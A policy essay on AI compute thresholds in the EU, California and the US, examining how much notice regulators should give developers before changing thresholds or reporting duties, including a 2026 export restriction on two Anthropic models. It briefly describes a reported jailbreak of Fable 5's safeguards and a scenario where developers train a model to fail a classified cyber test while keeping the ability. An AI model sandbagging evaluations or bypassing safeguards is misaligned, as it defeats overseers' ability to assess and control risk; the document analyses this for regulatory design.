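# Changing AI compute thresholds and reporting duties without advance notice to developers

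## What compute thresholds do and what notice of a change means

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies to the developer of an AI model. The European Union and California both have one in force. A company whose training run passes the threshold may have to notify a public authority and test the model for dangerous abilities. These thresholds become outdated quickly, and a developer can sometimes comply with the wording of one while defeating its purpose, so the rules eventually have to change. Few writers have directly addressed how much to tell developers before a change.

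A developer who learns early that a rule is about to tighten can avoid it by starting a training run sooner or redesigning the run. But a regulator who acts without warning or consultation misses information that only developers have, risks losing in court, and gives up some of the legitimacy that later compliance depends on.

### Counting the operations

Training uses data to repeatedly adjust a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and training compute is the total arithmetic over the whole run. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations (roughly, additions or multiplications). Training compute is a quantity, like kilometres driven, whereas a chip's performance is a speed, measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses Nvidia's A100 chip as an example. The A100 performs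 at most 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice, because no cluster keeps its chips at full speed.

Developers have two ways of arriving at the total, and the guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued on the EU's AI Act provide for both in an annex. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the time they ran and by the share of full speed they reached. The architecture-based method starts from the design of the model and the amount of training data. For an ordinary language model a common rule of thumb is

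C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes out at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

It is harder to decide which operations to count. Pre-training, the first large run on general data, has usually taken most of the computation. Developers then refine the model by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and they may also use one model to generate training data for another. Recital 111 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage in its preamble, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's guidelines do the same. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, because scaling laws, the measured relations between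 compute and performance, describe pre-training. They also argued that recounting after every round of fine-tuning would burden many downstream firms, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. In the cases they knew, it never added more than about 14%, except for one small robotics model. Their percentages are from 2024. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so the choice of what to count can now more easily determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

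### Why legislators chose this measure

Heim and Koessler's paper, written in mid-2024, made the first full case for using compute as a legal trigger. Parts of it are now out of date. No developer had then officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, and the American executive order it discusses, which set a reporting duty at that level, is no longer in force. Its reasoning has held up better. More training compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater ability, and a more capable model can do more harm if it fails or someone misuses it. These links are all loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk and would use it only as an initial filter, to pick out the models that regulators should examine more closely by other means.

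The remaining reasons are practical. A company that rents out computing power can verify how much a customer used without seeing the model's design. The duty also falls on firms that can pay for it. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming a rental price they admit is optimistic. Developers can also estimate how much compute a run will use before training begins, so precautions can start on time.

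That last advantage has a drawback, because a developer who knows the size of its run in advance also knows whether a coming rule will cover it. Heim and Koessler answer that compute thresholds are difficult to circumvent, since a developer who cuts compute gets a less capable model. This is convincing for large cuts, but much less so for a run planned at 1.05 × 10^25 operations, which could drop just below 10^25 with almost no loss of capability. It also does not apply to a developer who uses the same amount of compute but changes the date of the run or how the operations are classified.

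### The thresholds in force

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the AI Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still lists the EU threshold as 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, though the provider may try to show otherwise. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments of that date postponed duties on high-risk AI systems but left those on general-purpose models in place. Under its guidelines, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law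 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

| Threshold | Duties above it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft and attack | The Commission, by delegated act (an amendment that Parliament or Council can veto) |
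| California, 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large companies also publish a risk framework and send the state regular risk summaries | The state legislature, by amending the Act |
| EU guidelines, 10^23 FLOP | Documentation, transparency and a copyright policy | The Commission, by revising its guidelines |

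### Why the numbers have to move

A compute threshold that suits its purpose when enacted will become less suitable over time, and it is not obvious whether a regulator should then raise or lower it. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a regulator who wants to keep covering models of that ability must lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as the upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because society may meanwhile learn to withstand what such models can do, or defenders may gain more from them than attackers. However, the same progress puts that level of ability within reach of startups and university groups, who would bear the regulatory burden if the threshold were lowered.

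Cheaper chips are another reason to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of compute per dollar every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. As compute gets cheaper, more developers cross the threshold, even though a model trained at that level is no more dangerous than before. Regulators may also have reason to raise the threshold if they study the models above it and find that most are harmless.

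Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, already lists 33 models that it estimates were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it believes fall below that level but cannot rule out. Two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The list stops in mid-2025, so these counts are minimums. A later Epoch AI summary gives Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. If the estimate for Claude Opus 4 holds, at least three models are above California's threshold of 10^26. Many developers do not publish their training compute. When Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

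Forecasts are much higher. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, and concluded that regulators would have to handle the larger number of models or raise the threshold. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database, so they are not fully independent, and both assume that developers will keep scaling up training runs much as before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives some reason to doubt that assumption, because the large companies have invested heavily in algorithmic efficiency, and Grok 4, despite a record amount of pre-training data, was not markedly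 better than smaller models such as GPT-5. If this is the pattern, fewer models will cross a fixed threshold than the forecasts imply, and more of the models worth watching will fall below it, which would be a reason to lower the threshold or reconsider what it measures.

All the thresholds in the table are fixed until someone with authority changes them. A self-adjusting threshold follows a formula, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that such a threshold would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, whereas a fixed threshold catches more each year. Because everyone knows the formula, nobody has to decide whether to announce each change. But developers may keep the largest run secret, and a company halfway through training cannot know what the threshold will be once a rival finishes a larger run. A model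 of a given ability also drops out of scope as the frontier advances, even though it is no safer than before.

Heim and Koessler would therefore let regulators correct even a self-adjusting threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, likewise combine dynamic adjustment with regular reviews by regulators and expert groups. Regulators will still make some discretionary changes under either design, so the problem of giving developers notice will remain.

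### Four kinds of change

A regulator can lower or raise a compute threshold, change how developers count compute, or add a reporting duty. The value of knowing about a change early depends on which kind it is.

Suppose a state lowers its threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 would become subject to the reporting duty. With a few months' notice, it could avoid the duty by shrinking the run, or by finishing before the new threshold takes effect if the rule exempts completed models (grandfathering). The notice benefits developers with runs planned between the old and new thresholds, but not those far above or far below both.

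Developers can exploit little from advance notice that a compute threshold will rise. A developer might postpone compliance work or hold a release until the duty lapses, and the public would lose some months of reports. But notice also spares companies the expense of preparing for a duty that is about to end, so a regulator has hardly any reason to keep the change secret.

Changes to the counting rules are less visible than changes to the threshold number and can matter more. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 FLOP of synthetic data generation is above the EU's 10^25 threshold if both amounts count and below it if only pre-training does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that modify someone else's model become providers in their own right only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. Changing that fraction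 would change which companies are bound, even if the threshold stayed at 10^25. Changes that close loopholes will often be changes to the counting rules, and advance notice probably helps developers most in these cases. A developer that has built its training around a gap in the count is already watching the boundary and can move the work into whatever category the new rule leaves out.

Advance notice doesn't help developers avoid most new reporting duties. A company can't time a serious incident to avoid reporting it, so notice only lets it set up its reporting channels sooner, which is what the regulator wants. The exception is a duty triggered by something the developer can time or move. Erben and colleagues propose, for instance, that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training. A company that knew such a rule was coming could commit the resources a month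 earlier to avoid the notification. A duty to report large computing clusters might lead a company to build its next one abroad.

### Three things that "notice" covers

Notice can mean three things that a regulator can give or withhold separately, though people often conflate them when arguing about it. Advance warning is any public sign, official or leaked, that a rule is about to change. A chance to comment lets developers and others submit written views to a regulator who must consider them. Lead time is the number of days between a rule's publication and the day it becomes binding.

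The ordinary US rulemaking procedure, notice and comment, usually gives developers advance warning, a chance to comment, and lead time before a rule takes effect. Publishing the proposal warns developers, because a regulator cannot consult the whole public about a rule and also keep it secret. It can, however, consult the public afterwards. A US agency that invokes the good cause exception, which excuses it from seeking prior comment in some circumstances, may issue an interim final rule that binds at once or soon after publication, and take comments later. Developers then get no warning and can comment only after the rule is issued, and the agency may give them sixty days of lead time or none. A regulator could also consult a few companies in confidence. That would provide some of the information without a public warning, but it would give those companies the advantage that secrecy was meant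 to deny them.

With the 10^23 threshold in the EU guidelines, by contrast, developers had ample warning and a chance to comment, but only 15 days with the final number. The Commission consulted on a working paper that proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It published the final text, with a number ten times higher, on 18 July 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August. The short lead time did little harm because the change released models from the duties. If the Commission had instead lowered the threshold from 10^23 to 10^22, companies with models just above 10^22 would have had two weeks to prepare for duties that the draft had not imposed on them.

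Lead time is the most troublesome of the three, because a company can use the weeks it needs to build a reporting system to finish a training run before the rule takes effect. With a look-back date, the regulator can give companies time to prepare without exempting the runs they start in the meantime. It announces that the duty will cover every run begun after that day, takes comments on the details, and sets the first reporting deadline some months later.

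## US federal reporting and review of frontier models, 2023 to 2026

Between October 2023 and June 2026, the US federal government tried four ways of scrutinising frontier models, the most capable models of their time. President Biden imposed compute thresholds by executive order without seeking public comment. The Department of Commerce then proposed a permanent reporting rule and gave the public 30 days to respond. In June 2026, President Trump told agencies to build a classified test to identify models of concern. Ten days later, Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models by letter, without consulting the public or giving the company time to prepare.

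### The interim thresholds of Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Anyone with a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

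Biden left it to Commerce to define which models and clusters were large enough, and to update the definition regularly. But the duty did not wait for Commerce. Until the department acted, these interim thresholds applied:

- for models in general, more than 10^26 operations
- for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data, more than 10^23 operations
- for clusters, a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with all the machines in one data centre and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second

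A cluster at that limit would need about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Running at full speed, it would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

Commerce collected the first reports by survey. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS described the survey in a rule it proposed later that year (Federal Register, 2024). It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Act requires public comment only on regulations, which probably explains how BIS could act within three months. However, a survey reaches only the companies an agency already knows about.

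Biden set these thresholds without public comment, but advance notice would have given developers very little chance to avoid them. BIS noted in September 2024 that the threshold of 10^26 operations still exceeded the compute used by "all or virtually all models in use". Developers also could not have avoided reporting by finishing a large run early, because the interim threshold covered any model trained with that much compute, whenever the run took place, and the duties to report on weights and test results applied to finished models too.

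A developer could still stay below the threshold by planning a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, but this was just as easy after the order as before it. Issuing a rule without notice prevents only the steps that a developer must take before the rule takes effect. Developers can design around a published threshold for as long as it is in force, and only keeping the threshold secret would prevent that.

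Biden chose a slower procedure for cloud providers. Although he was relying on emergency powers, he told Commerce to propose regulations before requiring the providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

### The reporting rule that Commerce proposed in 2024

BIS published its proposal for a permanent rule on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. The rule would have covered any company that was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring or building a large cluster, or that planned to do either within six months. The company would first send a short notification by email. BIS would then reply with detailed questions on the same subjects as the executive order and any other safety or national security concerns.

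| What the company had to do | When |
|---|---|
| Notify BIS of current activities and those planned for the next six months | Every quarter, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answer BIS's questions | Within 30 days |
| Complete an incomplete notification or answer | Within 14 days of being told |
| Answer follow-up questions | Within 7 days |
| Confirm that it had nothing further to report | Every quarter, for seven quarters after its last reportable activity |

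BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. A company that failed to notify could face a compulsory demand for the information or criminal prosecution, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for general models and left biological models to a separate survey. In the definition of a cluster, BIS raised the network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exempt some slower clusters from reporting. It also dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. Under the executive order, a company could have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between two linked sites, and the new wording would have prevented this.

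The BIS proposal also changed what counted toward the threshold. The executive order applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the proposal applied to a training run of more than 10^26. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and some months later applies reinforcement learning with another 5 × 10^25. The total is 1.4 × 10^26, but neither stage passes the threshold alone. BIS defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it might have added the stages together, but the text is unclear. A public comment period can reveal such gaps before a rule becomes final.

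BIS expected to update the thresholds as the technology advanced. It suggested that updates might limit the number of companies covered, which implies that it expected to raise the thresholds. The proposed regulation set no procedure or timetable for updates. Because the thresholds were written into the regulation, BIS would have had to amend it each time it changed them, and the Defense Production Act has its own procedure for such amendments.

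### What the commenters wanted

Some of the industry reaction was favorable. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, opened its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) by welcoming the bureau's efforts and offering its comments in support of them.

The most basic objection was to using compute as the measure. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, asked BIS to replace the fixed compute threshold with one based on model performance, and to adjust it as capabilities and risks changed. It pointed out that the AI Safety Institute, another part of Commerce, was already recommending that developers assess risk by capability. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported compute as an interim threshold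 that would evolve. Its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* agreed that the cost of reporting was minimal compared with the cost of developing a large model, but asked BIS to state more clearly what information it would require.

Other groups thought the rule too weak. Encode, which campaigns on AI policy, pointed out that quarterly reporting could leave BIS unaware of a serious problem for two and a half months. It cited a press report that one large developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model, which the team judged unsafe after release. Encode wanted BIS to be able to demand information outside the quarterly schedule, in the two weeks before or after a large training run began and in the two weeks before a release. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked that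 companies report unforeseen model behaviour within a week of discovering it.

BIS got useful criticism from these comments, and the delay did little harm. The interim thresholds stayed in force during the consultation, so a developer could not use the 30 days to avoid reporting a large run. Consulting while an interim rule is already in place is a practical answer to the conflict between warning and secrecy. The protection was incomplete here because BIS enforced the interim duty by surveying selected companies, and a developer it had overlooked might have gone unnoticed until the permanent rule was in place.

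BIS never issued the permanent rule. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), 101 days after comments on the proposed rule had closed. The revocation removed the instruction on which the proposal was based, but the President kept the underlying statutory power to demand information.

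A faster procedure might have produced a final rule by then, and revoking the order alone would not have ended that rule. Commerce would have had to repeal it through another regulation, normally with another 30 days of comment. But the new administration did not want the reporting duty, so this would only have delayed its end.

### The Defense Production Act's own procedure

The Act exempts its regulations from the rulemaking provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies make rules. Section 4559 of title 50 of the U.S. Code sets out a shorter procedure instead. An agency must publish the regulation in the Federal Register, allow at least 30 days for public comment, consider every comment, and publish written responses with the final regulation. BIS's 30-day comment period in 2024 was therefore the legal minimum.

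The agency can waive advance publication and comment if it meets three conditions:

- the responsible officer finds that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make the normal procedure impracticable
- the regulation is temporary
- the agency publishes the finding and brief reasons with the temporary regulation, and allows at least 30 days of comment before any regulation becomes final

If the 2024 rule had become final and BIS had then found a developer splitting its training into stages to stay below 10^26, BIS could have published a temporary regulation adding the stages together. The change could have taken effect the same day, because the Act also excludes the usual 30-day gap between publication and effect. BIS would then have taken comments for a month, answered them, and made the change permanent or dropped it. The Act doesn't limit how long a temporary regulation may last, so an agency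 could leave one in place for years and postpone its duty to answer comments.

It is less clear that a loophole would justify the waiver. The officer must find that taking comments first is impracticable, but a regulator worried about repositioning could take comments. Its concern is that doing so would give developers time to act. The good cause exception in the general law fits that concern better because it also applies when notice would be contrary to the public interest, a ground that section 4559 lacks.

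Before 1992, the section only required an agency to state that it had consulted industry representatives, or that special circumstances made consultation impracticable or "contrary to the interest of the national defense". A court could not strike down the rule on the ground that this statement was false. In 1992 Congress replaced private consultation with public comment and kept only impracticability as a ground for skipping it. A developer challenging a surprise change could argue that Congress deliberately removed the national defense ground. BIS could answer that a consultation that defeats its own purpose is in effect impracticable. That answer would be much stronger if BIS could point to a training run due to finish within the 30-day comment period than if it only feared that someone might start one.

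The Act may also have expired when an emergency comes, because most of it lapses unless Congress keeps extending it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) shows that the deadline of 30 September 2025 passed before Congress extended it in November. The few permanent provisions do not include section 4559 or the power to demand information. A further extension ran to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill to add five years. Trump used the Act again on 22 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so his administration evidently considered it still in force.

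### Executive Order 14409 and its classified benchmark

Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order contains no compute threshold and does not define the level of cyber capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to set that level and develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides whether each model is covered and must consult other officials (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

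The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary review with developers. A developer may ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may help choose which partners get it early. Trump expressly ruled out reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or approval. He also included the standard clause that the order gives nobody a right to sue.

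This is close to what ITIF asked for in 2024, a performance-based threshold that can move as models improve. But ITIF made its request in a public comment, and outsiders cannot comment on a classified benchmark in the same way. The test also covers only cyber capabilities. The new order has no equivalent to the 2023 order's separate threshold for biological models.

The public had no formal chance to comment on Executive Order 14409, but some companies influenced it. Trump had planned to sign a version in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) notes that the White House had invited leading AI executives to that signing. Lennett calls the May draft nearly identical to the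 final order, while SiliconANGLE describes the final order as narrower. Both descriptions largely fit the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, which found two notable differences. The final order added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted and cut the government's access period from a maximum of 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

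The government warned a few large companies and gave them a chance to object, and the period they disliked shrank by two-thirds. Smaller developers and outside researchers had no comparable chance, so the government heard only from the companies it had chosen, which had the most to gain from a softer rule.

It was unclear from the start how voluntary the review would be in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that an order voluntary in form could have mandatory implications. The Congressional Research Service raised the opposite concern, that coverage would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

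### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the second week of June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that make it suitable for the public. The company received a government directive on the two models at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Some reports give the date as 13 June. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* places it early that day, which matches Indian time.

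Reports also differ on what the government ordered. Anthropic called it a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals. In the letter, which Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an individual licence before supplying either model to any foreign destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. In practice, the licence requirement also meant suspending foreign nationals' access, because Anthropic had no licence.

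Lutnick acted under export control law, using the power to restrict civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. He did not rely on Executive Order 14409, and the classified benchmark was not due for another seven weeks. He named two models rather than applying a public or secret threshold, much as Commerce had named chips and customers in its earlier "is informed" letters. Trump's promise not to create compulsory licensing did not prevent this, because it concerned only what his order authorised and left existing statutory powers untouched.

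Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN that Amazon had found the jailbreak and that the government believed it gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that the demonstration found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said it had checked that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

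Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos again in the last full week of June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, but this reversal does not settle the question. Gold reports that Anthropic had worked with officials on undisclosed risks, which suggests there was something to fix, but it is equally possible that officials came to accept the company's account. In a post that appears in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Lutnick mentions only two weeks of work to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

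The order gave no lead time. It restricted only foreign nationals' access, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, Americans included, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying at once. The programmer Simon Willison, who was running an automatic check on Fable 5 every minute that evening, recorded his access ending at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived (Willison 2026). A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have built such controls and kept serving the customers the order did not cover.

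Still, officials had some reason to act quickly. If the jailbreak was as serious as they apparently believed, a public warning would have told attackers that they had a few days left to use it. But that reason for secrecy applies much less to Anthropic, which controlled all access to the models and could have switched them off at any moment. Officials could have called the company on Friday morning, shown it the evidence and asked for an answer by the evening. If Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 was correct, they would have learned it before cutting off a product that the company says had reached hundreds of millions of people. In fact, the technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday.

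Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. It also pointed out that it had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others. A company deciding whether to volunteer for review under Executive Order 14409 would have seen that this cooperation gave Anthropic little protection. OpenAI was also wary. The White House had asked it to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

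Not giving reasons hurt the government too. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to drop its limits on military uses of its models. There is no evidence that the June order was connected with that dispute, but because Commerce did not disclose its reasons, people who suspected retaliation had no official explanation to check their suspicion against.

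### Can a threshold work if nobody knows it?

The argument for an unpublished threshold is that developers can size a training run to fall just under a public compute limit, but not under one they don't know. If the limit might be anywhere between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, the only sure way to avoid reporting is to stay below 3 × 10^25 and accept a much weaker model. Most developers would probably report instead.

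Keeping the score that triggers duties secret matters less for a capability test than for a compute threshold, because a developer can choose the size of a training run in advance but not a model's hacking ability. A developer who had the test questions, however, could train the model to fail those tasks while keeping its ability on similar ones. Publishing the questions might also show attackers which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous. These are good reasons to classify the test's contents, but they do not obviously apply to the score.

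Developers could also work out a secret threshold through the procedure that Trump ordered, which lets them ask whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer has its own cyber test, scored from 0 to 100, that ranks models in roughly the same order as the classified one. By asking each time about a model in the middle of the remaining range, it could locate the threshold to within about 3 points after five answers. In practice the process would be slower and less exact, but the developers with the most models to submit would learn the most. A small company preparing its first submission would not know where the threshold was. An unpublished threshold may therefore favour the large developers it is meant to restrain.

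Executive Order 14409 is also a poor test of whether secrecy prevents repositioning, because developers can decline the review whether or not they know the threshold.

The objections become serious once the duty is compulsory. A developer can estimate a training run's compute in advance, but under a classified benchmark it learns whether a model is covered only when the model is developed enough for officials to test. By then it has spent most of the money. It cannot plan to comply, and penalising it for guessing wrong would be unfair. It also has trouble contesting a decision, because it cannot see the test and the order gives it no right to sue.

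Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct, which harms the regulator as much as the developer. BIS published its 2024 proposal, and within a month Encode had pointed out a two-and-a-half-month gap in the schedule. If the NSA's benchmark contains a mistake of that size, such as missing a whole class of attack, only people with clearance can notice it. Independent researchers with clearance could catch some of these errors. Trump's order allows agencies to share assessments with researchers "as appropriate" but does not require it.

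A regulator could get most of the benefit of secrecy with fewer drawbacks by reviewing models in two stages. A published compute threshold would determine which models developers must submit, and officials would then use a classified test to decide which of those need further precautions. Developers would know in advance whether they had to take part but could not prepare for the specific questions. They could still shrink a training run to avoid submitting the model, so the threshold would have to be low enough that doing so meant giving up real capability. Before a second-stage decision took effect, officials would need to give the developer their reasons in confidence and let it reply, with a deadline of days or even hours in an emergency.

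## The EU's 10^25 threshold and the procedure for changing it

The US Commerce Department's letter took Anthropic's two models offline within five hours. The European Commission cannot change its compute threshold that quickly. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wrote the 10^25 FLOP threshold into the AI Act. The Commission can amend it by delegated act, but Parliament and the Council each have several months to block an amendment, during which developers can read the new number. To move faster without changing the number, the Commission has to either designate a single model or change how developers count computation.

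### What happens above 10^25

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as measured by benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so the Commission doesn't have to test for them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training ends.

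The provider may attach arguments against the classification, but under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, they can succeed only "exceptionally" and because of the model's "specific characteristics". A developer might show that most of its model's computation went to video and that the model is poor at everything else. It would have a harder time arguing that 10^25 has become an ordinary amount of compute, since that would be equally true of every other model trained with that much.

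According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information from developers, examine their models and require corrective measures. It can also fine developers that fail to comply up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. As explained earlier, these can be reasons either to lower the threshold or to raise it. The Commission may also add benchmarks and indicators. But the article sets no date for a review, so in practice the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

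### How long a delegated act takes

The European Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the procedure. The Commission must first consult experts designated by the member states, but the article sets no minimum time for this. The Commission normally also publishes a draft delegated act for four weeks of public feedback, which is a developer's main chance to comment. This feedback period comes from the Commission's own procedural rules, not the AI Act.

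Once the Commission adopts the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council simultaneously. Either can object within three months or extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the Commission publishes the act in the EU's Official Journal. It takes effect on the date set in the act or, if there is none, on the twentieth day after publication.

| Days for each step | Usual pace | With the extension | If everyone hurries |
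|---|---|---|---|
| Public feedback, with expert consultation alongside | 28 | 28 | 7, for experts only |
| Objection period | about 91 | about 182 | 14 |
| Publication to entry into force | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Total | about 139 | about 230 | 22 |

These totals leave out the time the Commission needs to write the draft, revise it after feedback and translate it. The 7 and 14 days in the last column are assumptions, since the Act sets no minimum for either step. The objection period ends early if Parliament and the Council both tell the Commission that they will not object, so the shortest lawful time depends on how quickly they do so. If they don't, the Commission needs at least three months and a day, even if it skips public feedback.

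Article 97 of the AI Act lacks the urgency clause found in some other EU laws, which lets a delegated act take effect immediately but ends it if Parliament or the Council later objects. The Commission therefore has no equivalent of a US interim final rule.

In an emergency, Parliament and the Council might do better to amend the AI Act themselves. They have legislated quickly before. The Commission proposed relaxing some environmental rules for farmers on 15 March 2024, and the change became law on 13 May. The process took 59 days, a month less than the ordinary objection period for a delegated act.

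If the Commission wanted to lower the threshold, developers could use the long warning to delay their duties, but probably not to escape them. Suppose it announced a cut from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 while a developer was halfway through a run of 7 × 10^24. The developer could rush to release the model before the change. But the presumption in Article 51 depends on how much computation went into a model, with no reference to when. On that wording, the presumption would apply to the finished model once the new threshold took effect, unless the delegated act exempted existing models. The developer would have gained a few months without duties.

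Those months could matter if the developer published the model's weights before it had to assess the risks. People would already have copied the weights by then, and the developer could not take the copies back. A Commission worried about this would have good reason to ask Parliament and the Council for early clearance.

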